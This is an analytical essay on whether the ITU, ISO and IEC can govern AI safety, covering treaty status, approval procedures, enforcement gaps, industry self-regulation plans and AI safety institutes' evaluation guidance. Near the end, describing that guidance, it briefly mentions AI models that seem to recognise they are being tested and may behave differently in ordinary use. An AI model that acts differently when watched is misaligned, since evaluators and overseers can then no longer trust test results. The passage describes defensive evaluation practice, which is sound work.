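# Can technical standards bodies govern AI safety? Lessons from the Recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union

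## The ITU and the legal status of its Recommendations

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It divides radio frequencies and satellite orbits among countries, helps poorer countries build networks, and publishes technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, doing or measuring something, so that different people can do it the same way. ITU Recommendations cover subjects such as dial-up modems, optical fibre systems and telephone numbering. The ITU's own counts of those in force vary from over 4,000 to over 6,000.

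ITU describes its Recommendations as non-mandatory until national laws adopt them, but reports a high level of compliance. The lawyer Jens Hinricher, in his 2004 article *The Law-Making of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*, repeats a former ITU Secretary-General's remark that states follow them almost universally. He also notes that modem boxes at the time advertised the Recommendation the modem met. Neither source is fully neutral, since ITU is assessing its own standards and Hinricher is sympathetic to it, and neither gives a compliance rate. Still, telephone networks around the world connect to one another, which would be hard to explain if operators ignored the rules for connecting.

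The ITU cannot compel anyone to follow its Recommendations, but most of the world's networks do. The Recommendations therefore have de facto authority, meaning that they shape conduct although no law obliges anyone to obey them. This is the basis for hoping that something similar might work for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or aims that their developers never intended. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on what the ITU is and what its various texts oblige people to do.

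### Who belongs, and what members may do

The ITU began in 1865 as a telegraph union. Before then, countries needed a huge number of separate agreements to run telegraph lines across borders, and by 1864 several regional conventions existed side by side. The union took its present name in 1932 and became a UN agency in 1947. It now brings together 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations, according to Business News This Week (2026). Hinricher thinks nothing else in the UN system matches this partnership of governments and private firms, or the way of making rules that grew out of it.

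Only member states can vote in the ITU. Under its Constitution, each has one vote at the union's world conferences, assemblies and study group meetings (a study group is a permanent committee that drafts and approves Recommendations). A state loses its vote if it falls two years behind with its dues. Companies and other organisations join as Sector Members, which can take a full part in the technical work, chair meetings and help adopt Recommendations.

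A company also needs its home state's approval to take part, under ITU's *Convention*, the treaty that supplements the Constitution. Some states let their companies apply directly to the Secretary-General but normally keep a right to object. The state can also end a company's participation later, with six months' notice. A state may authorise a Sector Member to act on its behalf, so the person who speaks for a country in a technical meeting can be a company's employee. Smaller participants can join a single study group as Associates, who take part in its work but not its decisions.

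The ITU's supreme organ is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all the member states meet every four years. It sets policy and budget limits and elects the leadership, and a Council of 48 states governs between conferences. The most recent conference ended in Doha in November 2026, and its agreed priorities included support for international AI standards, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026).

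The daily work happens in three sectors:

- The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) manages the radio spectrum and satellite orbits. It looks after a treaty, the Radio Regulations, and also issues Recommendations of its own.
- The Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes most of what people mean by ITU standards. It has ten study groups, listed by Restivo, in *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)*, with subjects that include security, future networks, multimedia and the economics of telecommunications.
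- The Telecommunication Development Sector (ITU-D) gives technical assistance, mainly to developing countries. Its conferences cannot produce treaties.

### Which texts bind whom

The ITU produces texts of very different legal weight, and people who speak loosely of "ITU rules" tend to run them together. In descending order of force:

| Text | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | Plenipotentiary Conference | Member states |
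| Radio Regulations | World radiocommunication conferences | Member states, subject to reservations |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | World conferences on international telecommunications | Member states, subject to reservations |
| Recommendations | Study groups or a sector's assembly | Nobody, until a law, licence, contract or treaty takes them up |
| Opinions | Assemblies and policy forums | Nobody |
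| Focus group reports | Temporary groups open to non-members | Nobody |

If the treaties conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and the Convention prevails over both sets of Regulations. The two sets have equal formal rank but have fared differently in practice, because members were divided over a 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, which set out general principles for international services.

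Even the binding texts have limited scope. Under Article 6 of the ITU Constitution, a state must observe the treaties in the stations and offices it runs, but only where these provide international services or could cause harmful interference to another country's radio services. It must also impose the same rules on the operators it authorises. The treaties therefore bind a private company only through its government. Military radio is largely exempt. States keep their "entire freedom" over it, but must prevent harmful interference so far as possible.

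A conference's revision of the Radio Regulations enters into force only for states that agree to be bound, and a state may sign with reservations. Under the Constitution, however, a state that signs without objecting applies the revision provisionally from the day it takes effect, and counts as having consented if it says nothing further for thirty-six months. Hinricher describes this as a system of contracting out, which is less attractive than it looks because of the technical disadvantages of staying outside. That seems right, and it suggests that much of the ITU's power comes from the disadvantages of not following the rules other states follow, even where there is a treaty.

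ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), which contains the standardization sector's rules of procedure, defines a Recommendation as an answer to a "Question", which is a description of an area of work that the members have agreed to study. The answer may give guidance, describe a preferred method or recommend a procedure. A Recommendation is "normative" in the technical sense that it specifies how a thing should be done, so an engineer can comply with it or fail to, but this does not make it legally binding.

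Could long obedience turn such a text into law by itself? Hinricher asks whether Recommendations are a new source of international law and answers that they are not, or not on their own: any legal force has to come through an existing source, such as a treaty or custom. Hinricher does think that steady compliance can harden into customary law, and goes as far as to say that an ITU-R Recommendation on frequencies for deep-space research has become part of international law by supplementing the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. This is a stretch. The document lists preferred frequency bands, and a preference that states find convenient is some way from an obligation. The ITU's own position, under which a Recommendation is voluntary until a law adopts it, is the safer reading. (The Radio Regulations also cite some Recommendations and make them compulsory in that way.)

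Opinions and focus group reports are weaker still. An opinion is a viewpoint, proposal or query that members address to study groups or other organisations. ITU (2026) ruled out "prescriptive regulatory outcomes" in advance for its 2026 policy forum and provided for reports and non-binding opinions by consensus. A focus group is a temporary body that works quickly on a narrow subject. ITU classes its specifications as non-normative, and many go to the parent study group, which may develop them into a Recommendation. A focus group report mentioned in AI news is therefore not an ITU standard, even if it has the ITU's name on the cover.

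### From proposal to Recommendation

A Recommendation starts when a member state or Sector Member sends a study group a written proposal for a new Question. The group considers whether the purpose is clear, how urgent the work is and whether anyone else is already doing it. ITU's rules also normally require at least four members to commit to supporting the work, for instance by writing contributions, supplying editors or hosting meetings. If the members present reach consensus, the proposal goes to an advisory group for review. If the subject has policy or regulatory implications, the member states must also approve the Question. They have two months to reply, and 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour.

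Working parties and smaller groups under a rapporteur then begin drafting. Company engineers do much of the drafting. Even the 2023 working text on revising the ITU's fast approval procedure lists Olivier Dubuisson of Orange, the French telecoms operator, as its contact.

When a draft is nearly ready, it goes through one of two approval processes. Technical texts go through the faster Alternative Approval Process, while texts with policy or regulatory implications go through the slower Traditional Approval Process, which requires a formal consultation of the member states. A Recommendation has the same status under either process. The Convention lists tariffs, accounting, numbering and addressing as examples of regulatory subjects for the standardization sector, and adds any text "where there is any doubt" about its scope. A study group can move a draft from one process to the other by consensus,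 and if consensus fails, the member states can vote on it.

ITU (2023), a working text of the relevant rules, sets out the steps of the fast procedure, and the edition that ITU approved in January 2024 did not change the process. The study group first gives its "consent", which means only that it judges the draft mature. A four-week last call follows, in which any member state or Sector Member may object, with reasons and suggested changes. Associates may comment too. If nobody raises more than spelling mistakes, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If there are substantive comments, experts try to resolve them, and the text goes either to a further review, which normally lasts three weeks according to ITU's *About AAP*, or to a study group meeting.

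At that meeting the members seek unopposed agreement. If they cannot get it, the draft still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. A company can therefore delay a Recommendation and force a discussion, but cannot stop it without support from member states. A single state can block fast-track approval at the meeting by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about whether it does. The draft then moves to the slow procedure or goes back for a new last call.

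ITU's *Resolution 1* sets out the slow procedure for approving a Recommendation. The study group first "determines" that a draft is mature. At least three months before the meeting that is to decide, the director of the sector's secretariat must notify all members and ask the member states whether the group may consider approval. Only states may answer, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. States that do not reply are not counted, and if none reply, the process goes on. At the meeting, the draft passes only if no state delegation opposes it; otherwise it fails, at least for the time being. A delegation with doubts can instead abstain, have its reservation printed with the text, or ask for four more weeks to consider.

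A single state can therefore block a Recommendation on this route. Companies have no formal say in the decision, even if they wrote much of the text. A study group that cannot agree may send the draft to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, where states can vote, but this is slow because the Assembly meets only every four years.

An ITU Recommendation on AI safety would probably have to take the slow route. The Convention does not mention AI, and a text on the format of a test report, for example, might pass as technical. But a standard that restricted what a model may do or when developers may release it would be very hard to present as free of regulatory implications, and any doubt about that is enough to require the slow route. Any single government present can therefore stop a safety standard on the subjects where it would have the most effect.

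Speed has been less of a problem than the ITU's reputation suggests. Until 1988 the standardization sector approved its texts only at the end of each four-year study period. According to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, approval took about two years in the early 1990s, nine months by the end of the decade, and as little as ten weeks from consent under the fast procedure of October 2000. The ten weeks exclude drafting and apply only to the fast procedure. The rules for the slow procedure seem unlikely to change soon. The ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2024) still contain the 2022 version of Resolution 1, and the ITU lists a revision for 2028 as a low priority.

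### ISO and IEC

Debates about AI often involve two other standards bodies, which are organisations that write technical standards by formal consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers almost every industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. The ITU prepares some information technology standards jointly with them, and all three share a patent policy. Most ITU Recommendations are free to download, but the joint texts are among the exceptions.

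The most important difference between the ITU and ISO or the IEC is in their membership. Governments created the ITU by treaty and hold the votes. ISO's members are national standards institutes, one for each country, and many of these are private organisations. The IEC's members are national committees. Neither body is based on a treaty between states. A company can join the ITU in its own name, whereas in ISO or the IEC its experts take part through their country's institute or committee. A foreign ministry that dislikes a draft can oppose it directly at the ITU, but at ISO it would have to persuade its national institute to do so.

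### Four tasks of governing

Governing a technology requires setting rules, getting people to follow them, checking whether they do, and acting when they do not. These four tasks are a useful test for any body proposed to govern AI safety. The ITU performs them much better in some areas of its work than in others.

The ITU's largest role is in managing radio spectrum. World radiocommunication conferences, normally held every three to four years, revise the Radio Regulations, which allocate frequency bands to particular services. States then assign frequencies to individual users. States are also responsible for enforcement and have a treaty duty to impose the rules on their operators. Operators have their own incentive to go through the system, because the ITU enters assignments in a Master International Frequency Register, and Hinricher notes that an entry gives the user international protection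 against interference.

Checks on compliance are more limited. Under the Convention, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau reviews the Register for entries that do not match actual use, but it amends or removes them in agreement with the administration concerned. It helps with cases of harmful interference at the request of an interested administration, and investigates where necessary. States have also promised to inform one another of infringements. The ITU therefore depends on governments for most of its information.

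The fourth task is the weakest. After an investigation, the Bureau prepares a report for the Radio Regulations Board to consider, with draft recommendations to the governments involved. The Board has twelve part-time members, elected as individuals, who must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. It cannot fine a state or switch off a transmitter. States that still disagree may negotiate or go to arbitration under the Constitution, and an additional protocol on compulsory settlement applies only to the states that joined it. Hinricher finds it surprising that the ITU has almost no strong means of policing its decisions, and attributes the general obedience to physics, since a state that causes interference damages its own use of the spectrum along with everyone else's. This explanation is plausible for a careless operator but less so for a state that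 deliberately jams a foreign broadcast, because the interference is what that state wants.

For ordinary Recommendations, the ITU performs the first task, setting the rule, and very little of the rest. Whether anyone follows the rule depends on the advantages of being able to connect, on buyers who ask for compliant equipment, and on governments that write a Recommendation into a law or licence. The states have a standing resolution on checking compliance, titled "conformance and interoperability", in the ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference 2023* (2023), and one study group deals with protocols and testing. But a manufacturer has no general duty to the ITU to submit its product for a test. The states' promise to report infringements to one another and the procedures for settling disputes cover the Constitution, the Convention and the two sets of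 Regulations, but not a Recommendation that no treaty has taken up. An operator that disregards such a Recommendation faces no penalty from the ITU, though it risks having equipment that does not work with anybody else's.

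## The case for governing AI safety through standards bodies

People who want standards bodies to govern AI safety generally accept that these bodies cannot punish anyone. They expect governments and large customers to do the enforcing, and think that what these need first is an agreed rule to enforce. Their argument has four premises:

1. A binding global treaty on AI is out of reach for now.
2. Standards bodies already seat states and companies together.
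3. Companies follow the voluntary texts of these bodies, and governments can take the texts into law.
4. Experts can express AI safety in technical standards.

If all four are true, standards bodies are the best available place to write global rules on AI safety. A stronger treaty is an alternative only if countries can agree on one. The standards would still be useful if the politics improved, since a later treaty could cite them.

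### Cihon's 2019 argument

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, gave the first full statement of this view in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He was worried about a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. He thought a specialised treaty body, like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation, might suit AI well, but existing standards bodies could start at once, and a new agency could adopt their standards later. There is a precedent in shipping, where the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO standards.

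Cihon first claims that standards spread good practice. In 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO's main standard on information security. For AI, Cihon proposed a safety standard that would begin as a checklist. Before starting a project, researchers would record exactly what the system was meant to do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would check its behaviour. Later versions could define high-risk projects and require outside certification, perhaps with live monitoring of anyone using large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon also wanted a single international standard for measuring the capabilities of AI systems. States could use it in an agreement, much as ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement.

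The second claim is that standards build trust between rivals. AI labs cannot easily see what their competitors are doing about safety, and publishing everything could be dangerous. A lab that publicly commits to a known standard gives its rivals some information about its practices without revealing its systems. Cihon adds that small agreements on definitions and measurement can lead to larger ones, and cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol. But the Vienna Convention was itself a treaty, so while the example supports starting with a modest agreement, it is little evidence of whether a voluntary standard would be enough to start with.

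Cihon's third claim, and the one that carries most of the weight, is that other institutions can enforce what standards bodies write. He describes several ways this can happen:

- World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require member states that regulate a product to use the relevant international standard where it is effective and appropriate. Other members can challenge national rules that depart from it.
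- Governments cite standards in their regulations and require them in public contracts. The US Department of Defense, for example, uses international standards when it buys software.
- Multinational companies demand compliance from their suppliers. They may also follow one large country's rules everywhere to save on administration, and then lobby other countries to bind their competitors too. DuPont did this after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals.
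- Compliance can protect a company in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums.

Cihon acknowledges that the trade rules are limited. Few disputes under them have ended successfully, and the rules allow exceptions for urgent problems of safety or national security, the areas where a government would most likely want to depart from a standard on advanced AI.

How much enforcement a standard needs depends on who benefits from it. An interconnection standard, such as Wi-Fi, lets separate systems work together, so each user gains by following it when others do. A safety standard limits harm to others, but the company that follows it bears the cost. Cihon calls these "network" and "enforced" standards, and accepts that enforced standards need outside pressure.

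Cihon's best evidence that such pressure can work is ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. It had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. Companies paid partly to improve their standing with environmental regulators. This shows that firms will spend substantial sums on a voluntary standard whose benefits go largely to other people. But they did so where regulators already existed, and the certificate is for good management and doesn't measure pollution. Cihon says that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems and that AI standards will not be a complete solution either.

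The most important limit Cihon concedes concerns basic research. Customers can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy a product that does not meet a standard. When a lab trains an experimental model for its own use, there is no customer to insist on safe procedures. The WTO rules do not help, since they cover products and the processes related to them. Cihon concludes that a safety standard for basic research is unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community, and that standards governing fundamental research have no precedent. This is a large gap for anyone who worries about what happens inside a lab before a model goes on sale.

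Cihon recommended the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, partly because governments already write ISO standards into regulation. He set the ITU aside because its scope had historically been narrower. He also complained that most leading AI organisations were missing from the national committees that feed into the ISO and IEC work. Of these organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee, and none sat on the British one.

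### The officials' case

Standards-body officials now make much the same argument and apply it to the ITU as well. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported several of their statements from AI for Good, the ITU's annual AI summit in Geneva. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, which left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on governing AI.

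Others at the summit were also gloomy about treaties. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said that agreement among its 193 member states was "almost impossible". Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, thought it would be difficult to get a treaty before the UN's next dialogue on AI governance in 2027. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. But standards bodies work by consensus too. If governments cannot agree on a treaty because they disagree about AI, they will bring some of that disagreement into the study groups.

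Officials answer that standards bodies have members who are used to working together. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the union "commands the broadest constituency" of states and companies, while 48 national members participate in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The United States and China both wanted to lead that committee. They settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing, as Cihon recounted in a July 2019 blog post, United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*. AI labs are also more involved than they were in 2019. OpenAI now has a standards lead who, on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, spoke of turning the company's internal risk management into a common language for customers.

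Metzger said at the 2026 summit that companies have a financial reason to comply, because following international standards gives them credibility and access to markets and makes them "more bankable". Two years earlier he had argued that voluntary standards matter to lawmakers too. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024), he said that at least 80 per cent of European standards in the IEC's field are IEC standards or derive from them. That is good evidence that regions will adopt international standards rather than write their own. However, it comes from electrical engineering, where the IEC has worked since 1906, and a European standard is not itself a law.

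*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, makes the business case for common standards. Countries are writing different AI laws, and companies that operate in many countries would like one set of technical requirements that helps them comply with all the laws. This gives them a reason to support common standards, though not necessarily strict ones.

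The officials' case also depends on whether a standard can capture safety. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) lists methods for testing AI systems, performance criteria and procedures for managing risk among the things that standards can define. Cihon notes that outside AI, engineers already use international standards for "functional safety" in cars and nuclear reactor software. Functional safety means assessing the risks of a system in operation and reducing them to a tolerable level.

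The number of existing AI standards is much weaker evidence. Lamanauskas, in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, counted 120 that the ITU had published by March 2025 and 130 more under development. In 2024, Seizo Onoe, the director of the ITU's standardization bureau, began his examples of this work with running networks, compressing video and saving energy. Even a good standard for using AI to manage a phone network does not show whether a powerful model is safe.

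### What the UN has asked for

Officials at standards bodies can say that governments have asked them to do this work. In the *Global Digital Compact*, a political agreement of September 2024, United Nations member states called on standards bodies to collaborate on "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". The states also committed to an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Compact covers only the non-military domain, and it sets no deadline for the standards and no minimum level of safety.

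ITU, ISO and IEC responded by holding a series of AI standards summits and building a shared database, which opened in July 2025 with over 700 standards and technical reports. ITU traces the database to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact, which it says proposed an "AI Standards Exchange". The wording in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* does not support this. Paragraph 58 calls for collaboration on standards, and the next two paragraphs concern linguistic diversity and help with building AI skills. The database may well be useful, but it only helps people find existing standards, and the states asked for standards that uphold safety.

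At their second summit, in December 2025, the three bodies issued the Seoul Statement (ITU, *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025*, 2026). They promised to consider the social setting in which people use AI, to study how standards affect human rights, to involve a wider range of participants, and to work with companies on training. None of the four commitments is to write a particular safety standard. Governments renewed their general support for AI standards at the ITU's Doha conference in 2026, but according to IT-Online, the purpose of those standards is to make communications technology more efficient and resilient.

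### Replies to the charges of slowness and toothlessness

Lamanauskas answers the common criticism that standards bodies are too slow for AI by saying that law is slower, and describes standards as an "agile, swift and flexible" way of meeting policy goals. Cihon writes in his blog post that a standard normally takes no more than four years from the start of work to publication, and that faster procedures exist. He contrasts this with the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which took nearly 40 years to acquire real force.

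Cihon's comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the time taken to publish a standard against the time taken for a set of principles to become enforceable, and a newly published standard may not be enforceable either. The privacy principles became enforceable only when the European Union acted. Four years is also long enough for AI to change a great deal, as it did between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026.

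Sergio Mujica, the head of ISO, has a better defence of the delay. He said in 2024 that he could produce a standard in two weeks by bringing two or three leading experts to his office, but it would lack the consensus, openness and participation of developing countries that make people accept a standard as legitimate. On this view, a text that many countries will use has to take longer. The officials do not deny that the delay is a serious drawback. Speakers on an ITU panel in 2025 called for faster work on AI standards, and Onoe (2026) wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that standards need to keep pace with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

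The officials respond to the criticism that standards lack enforcement power by saying that enforcement is somebody else's job. Lamanauskas said in an interview, which Mukherjee wrote up for the American Bazaar, that enforcement mostly "falls into national governments" and that the ITU helps them with it. Onoe makes a similar distinction, in which policy and regulation set the rules and standards supply practical tools for upholding them. Standards bodies would therefore take on the technical part of setting the rule, one of the four tasks of governing, and leave most of the rest to others.

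Standards bodies offer some help with checking whether products comply. The IEC runs conformity assessment systems, in which testers examine a product and certify that it meets a standard. The three bodies' Seoul Statement says conformity assessment reinforces international standards. But Metzger admitted in 2024 that nobody had yet worked out how to do it for products that use AI, and that the IEC had no service for them.

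This division of labour is a reasonable answer to the charge, since few people blame those who write building codes for not inspecting houses. But it makes the case depend heavily on national governments, especially in the few countries that are home to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. If one of those governments declines to act, the standard is voluntary there, and Cihon acknowledged that malicious actors could then ignore it.

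### The premises in dispute

Critics who want binding rules reject the claim that companies will follow voluntary standards when safety is expensive. Lamanauskas has pointed out that the mobile phone industry's competing standards, GSM and CDMA, converged over time. But phone companies stood to gain from convergence, and it is much less clear that an AI developer gains by accepting a costly limit. Some of these critics also think that treating a treaty as unachievable makes it so.

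Other critics doubt that standards bodies know enough to write an AI safety standard by themselves, and would share the work with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, expressed a related doubt in IAPP's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, saying that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not "how to measure good".

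The premise about membership is less disputed as a description of who may attend. People disagree about who writes the standards and whether the companies whose models matter most would adopt them.

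## The case for sharing the work with AI safety institutes and industry groups

Some researchers think standards bodies are good at recording what engineers already agree on, but poor at settling open questions. They propose that these bodies write general rules for AI and leave the fast-changing technical detail to AI safety institutes and industry groups. Two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, make the fullest argument for this in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025).

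### What 50 standards experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. Some write standards for the traditional bodies, some work for rivals such as business consortia, and others use standards in government or industry. They chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them.

The test case was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from internet text full of old prejudices, and many products can use the same model, so a single bias can spread to all of them. Roberts and Ziosi do not present the case as representative of AI safety. People disagree much more about what is fair than about whether a chatbot should help someone make a biological weapon, so the findings about values probably apply less well to other safety problems than the other findings do.

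The interviewees generally thought that international standards could help and that standards bodies had a good reputation with governments and industry. But they described four problems.

Companies have weak reasons to adopt the standards. Adoption was low, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. Many interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents. Certification might help, but developers change their models so often that a certificate could lose its value soon after it is issued. In some industries a dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified, as Walmart has done. AI developers sell to customers in every sector, so few buyers have that much leverage. This weakens pressure from large customers, one of the ways Cihon argued in 2019 that standards could be enforced.

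Fairness also raises questions of value that engineers cannot settle. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, selecting members of a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Standards committees are supposed to argue on technical grounds, and one ISO/IEC report avoids these value questions by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

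Participation in standards work is unequal. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggle to pay for it, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote in ISO and the IEC, so a large company can gain influence over several votes by placing experts on several national committees.

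The last problem is speed, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster procedures exist, but interviewees thought them still too slow for AI, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. It is also hard to widen participation without slowing the work further. Past efforts to do so caused delays because new members reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

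### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning established problems that experts largely agree on. "Leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models for emerging risks, should go to faster organisations. They note that ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s.

The paper also distinguishes standards, which give guidance on rules and processes, from specifications, which set finer technical requirements. A standard for shipping containers can list the required dimensions and strength, which is enough for a manufacturer to build and test a container. Advanced AI also needs specifications, because a standard might require a developer to evaluate a model before release without supplying the tests. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes performance and safety benchmarks, could supply some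 of them.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the traditional standards bodies form partnerships with AI safety institutes and industry groups, which work faster, rather than leave everything to them. They think that safety standards need outside pressure, and that the traditional bodies can add some through their certification schemes and links with governments. Newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force displaced ISO in setting internet standards, but those were interconnection standards, which companies wanted anyway. MLCommons already had a formal liaison with the ISO and IEC committee on AI, but the safety institutes' ties to standards bodies appeared weak.

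The proposal leaves standards bodies mostly with rules about process. Drawing on an analysis of over 500 AI standards, Schiff (2026) warned in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that such rules are easier to check but can encourage box-ticking. A developer could keep a perfect risk register and still release a dangerous model. Much of a model's safety would depend on the specifications, so it matters a great deal who writes them.

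### The missing developers and their own groups

Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn the procedures, since their products work without international standards. Cihon complained of a similar absence in 2019.

OpenAI now has a standards lead, which suggests more interest than before. But Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, so outsiders cannot easily check whether frontier developers now attend more often. There is better evidence that developers prefer to work in their own groups.

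The oldest of these is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. Roberts and Ziosi count its technical reports among the documents that often work like formal standards in practice. The Forum also runs an information-sharing arrangement, which is discussed in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The slides distinguish this kind of continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies a government body.

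Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want something stronger. They are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
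- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the government's own testers. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors. Competition law may also be an obstacle. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

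*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority is modeled on FINRA, the US financial industry's self-regulator. But US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An authority without mandatory membership or government supervision would depend on the goodwill of the companies it judged.

### Why Fort would bring in the safety institutes

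Safety institutes are less exposed to this objection, because they belong to governments. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that they should help write international standards for advanced AI. They employ technical experts, they already work with one another, and they can bring together companies and researchers at home. Fort compared three routes and rated each for its ability to keep up with AI, its legitimacy and its expertise:

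| Route | Keeping up | Legitimacy | Expertise | An example of what it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the EU and ten countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

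The ratings are Fort's own judgement. The routes can be pursued at the same time. Institutes could agree on a text among themselves and later submit it to the ISO and IEC committee. They would have a smaller role in that committee, advising their national standards bodies or getting an expert nominated to a working group.

Fort prefers ISO and the IEC to the ITU, partly because the ITU's place in the UN makes its work more political. Critics have also accused the ITU of weak procedures that let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and Fort says this drove away some major US companies. ISO and the IEC are independent of governments, and their joint committee had already published standards on AI terminology, robustness and risk management.

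The evidence against the ITU is fairly thin, since Fort's claim that its procedures are weak comes from a single think-tank analysis. Fort also acknowledges that ISO and the IEC are slow, typically revise a standard only every five years and, unlike the ITU, charge for most of their texts. Fort adds that most members of the joint committee lack deep expertise in AI and rely on people in their home countries for advice, which gives companies a chance to influence them. Advice from a safety institute could counter this.

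### What the institutes have published

Ten governments have since begun to write common guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run tests that a computer can mark, and much of it is specific enough for an evaluator to follow or break. For instance, evaluators should divide the test questions into three sets. They use a handful to explore how the model behaves and typically 70 to 80 per cent to adjust their prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent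 unseen for the final score. Otherwise, they may tune their method to the questions that determine that score.

Evaluators should also keep full logs, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and compare automatic marking with human judgements on a sample of answers. They should report any output stating that the model seems to be taking a test, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

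This is the kind of specification that Roberts and Ziosi wanted. It came quickly, about seven months after network members reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, 2026). But its scope is narrow. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, "propensity" tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Two evaluators could use it to measure a capability in the same way and still not have an agreed level at which that capability becomes too dangerous. Fort had thought that a group much like this one was well placed to set such thresholds. The UK's AISI promises further guidance, particularly on agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

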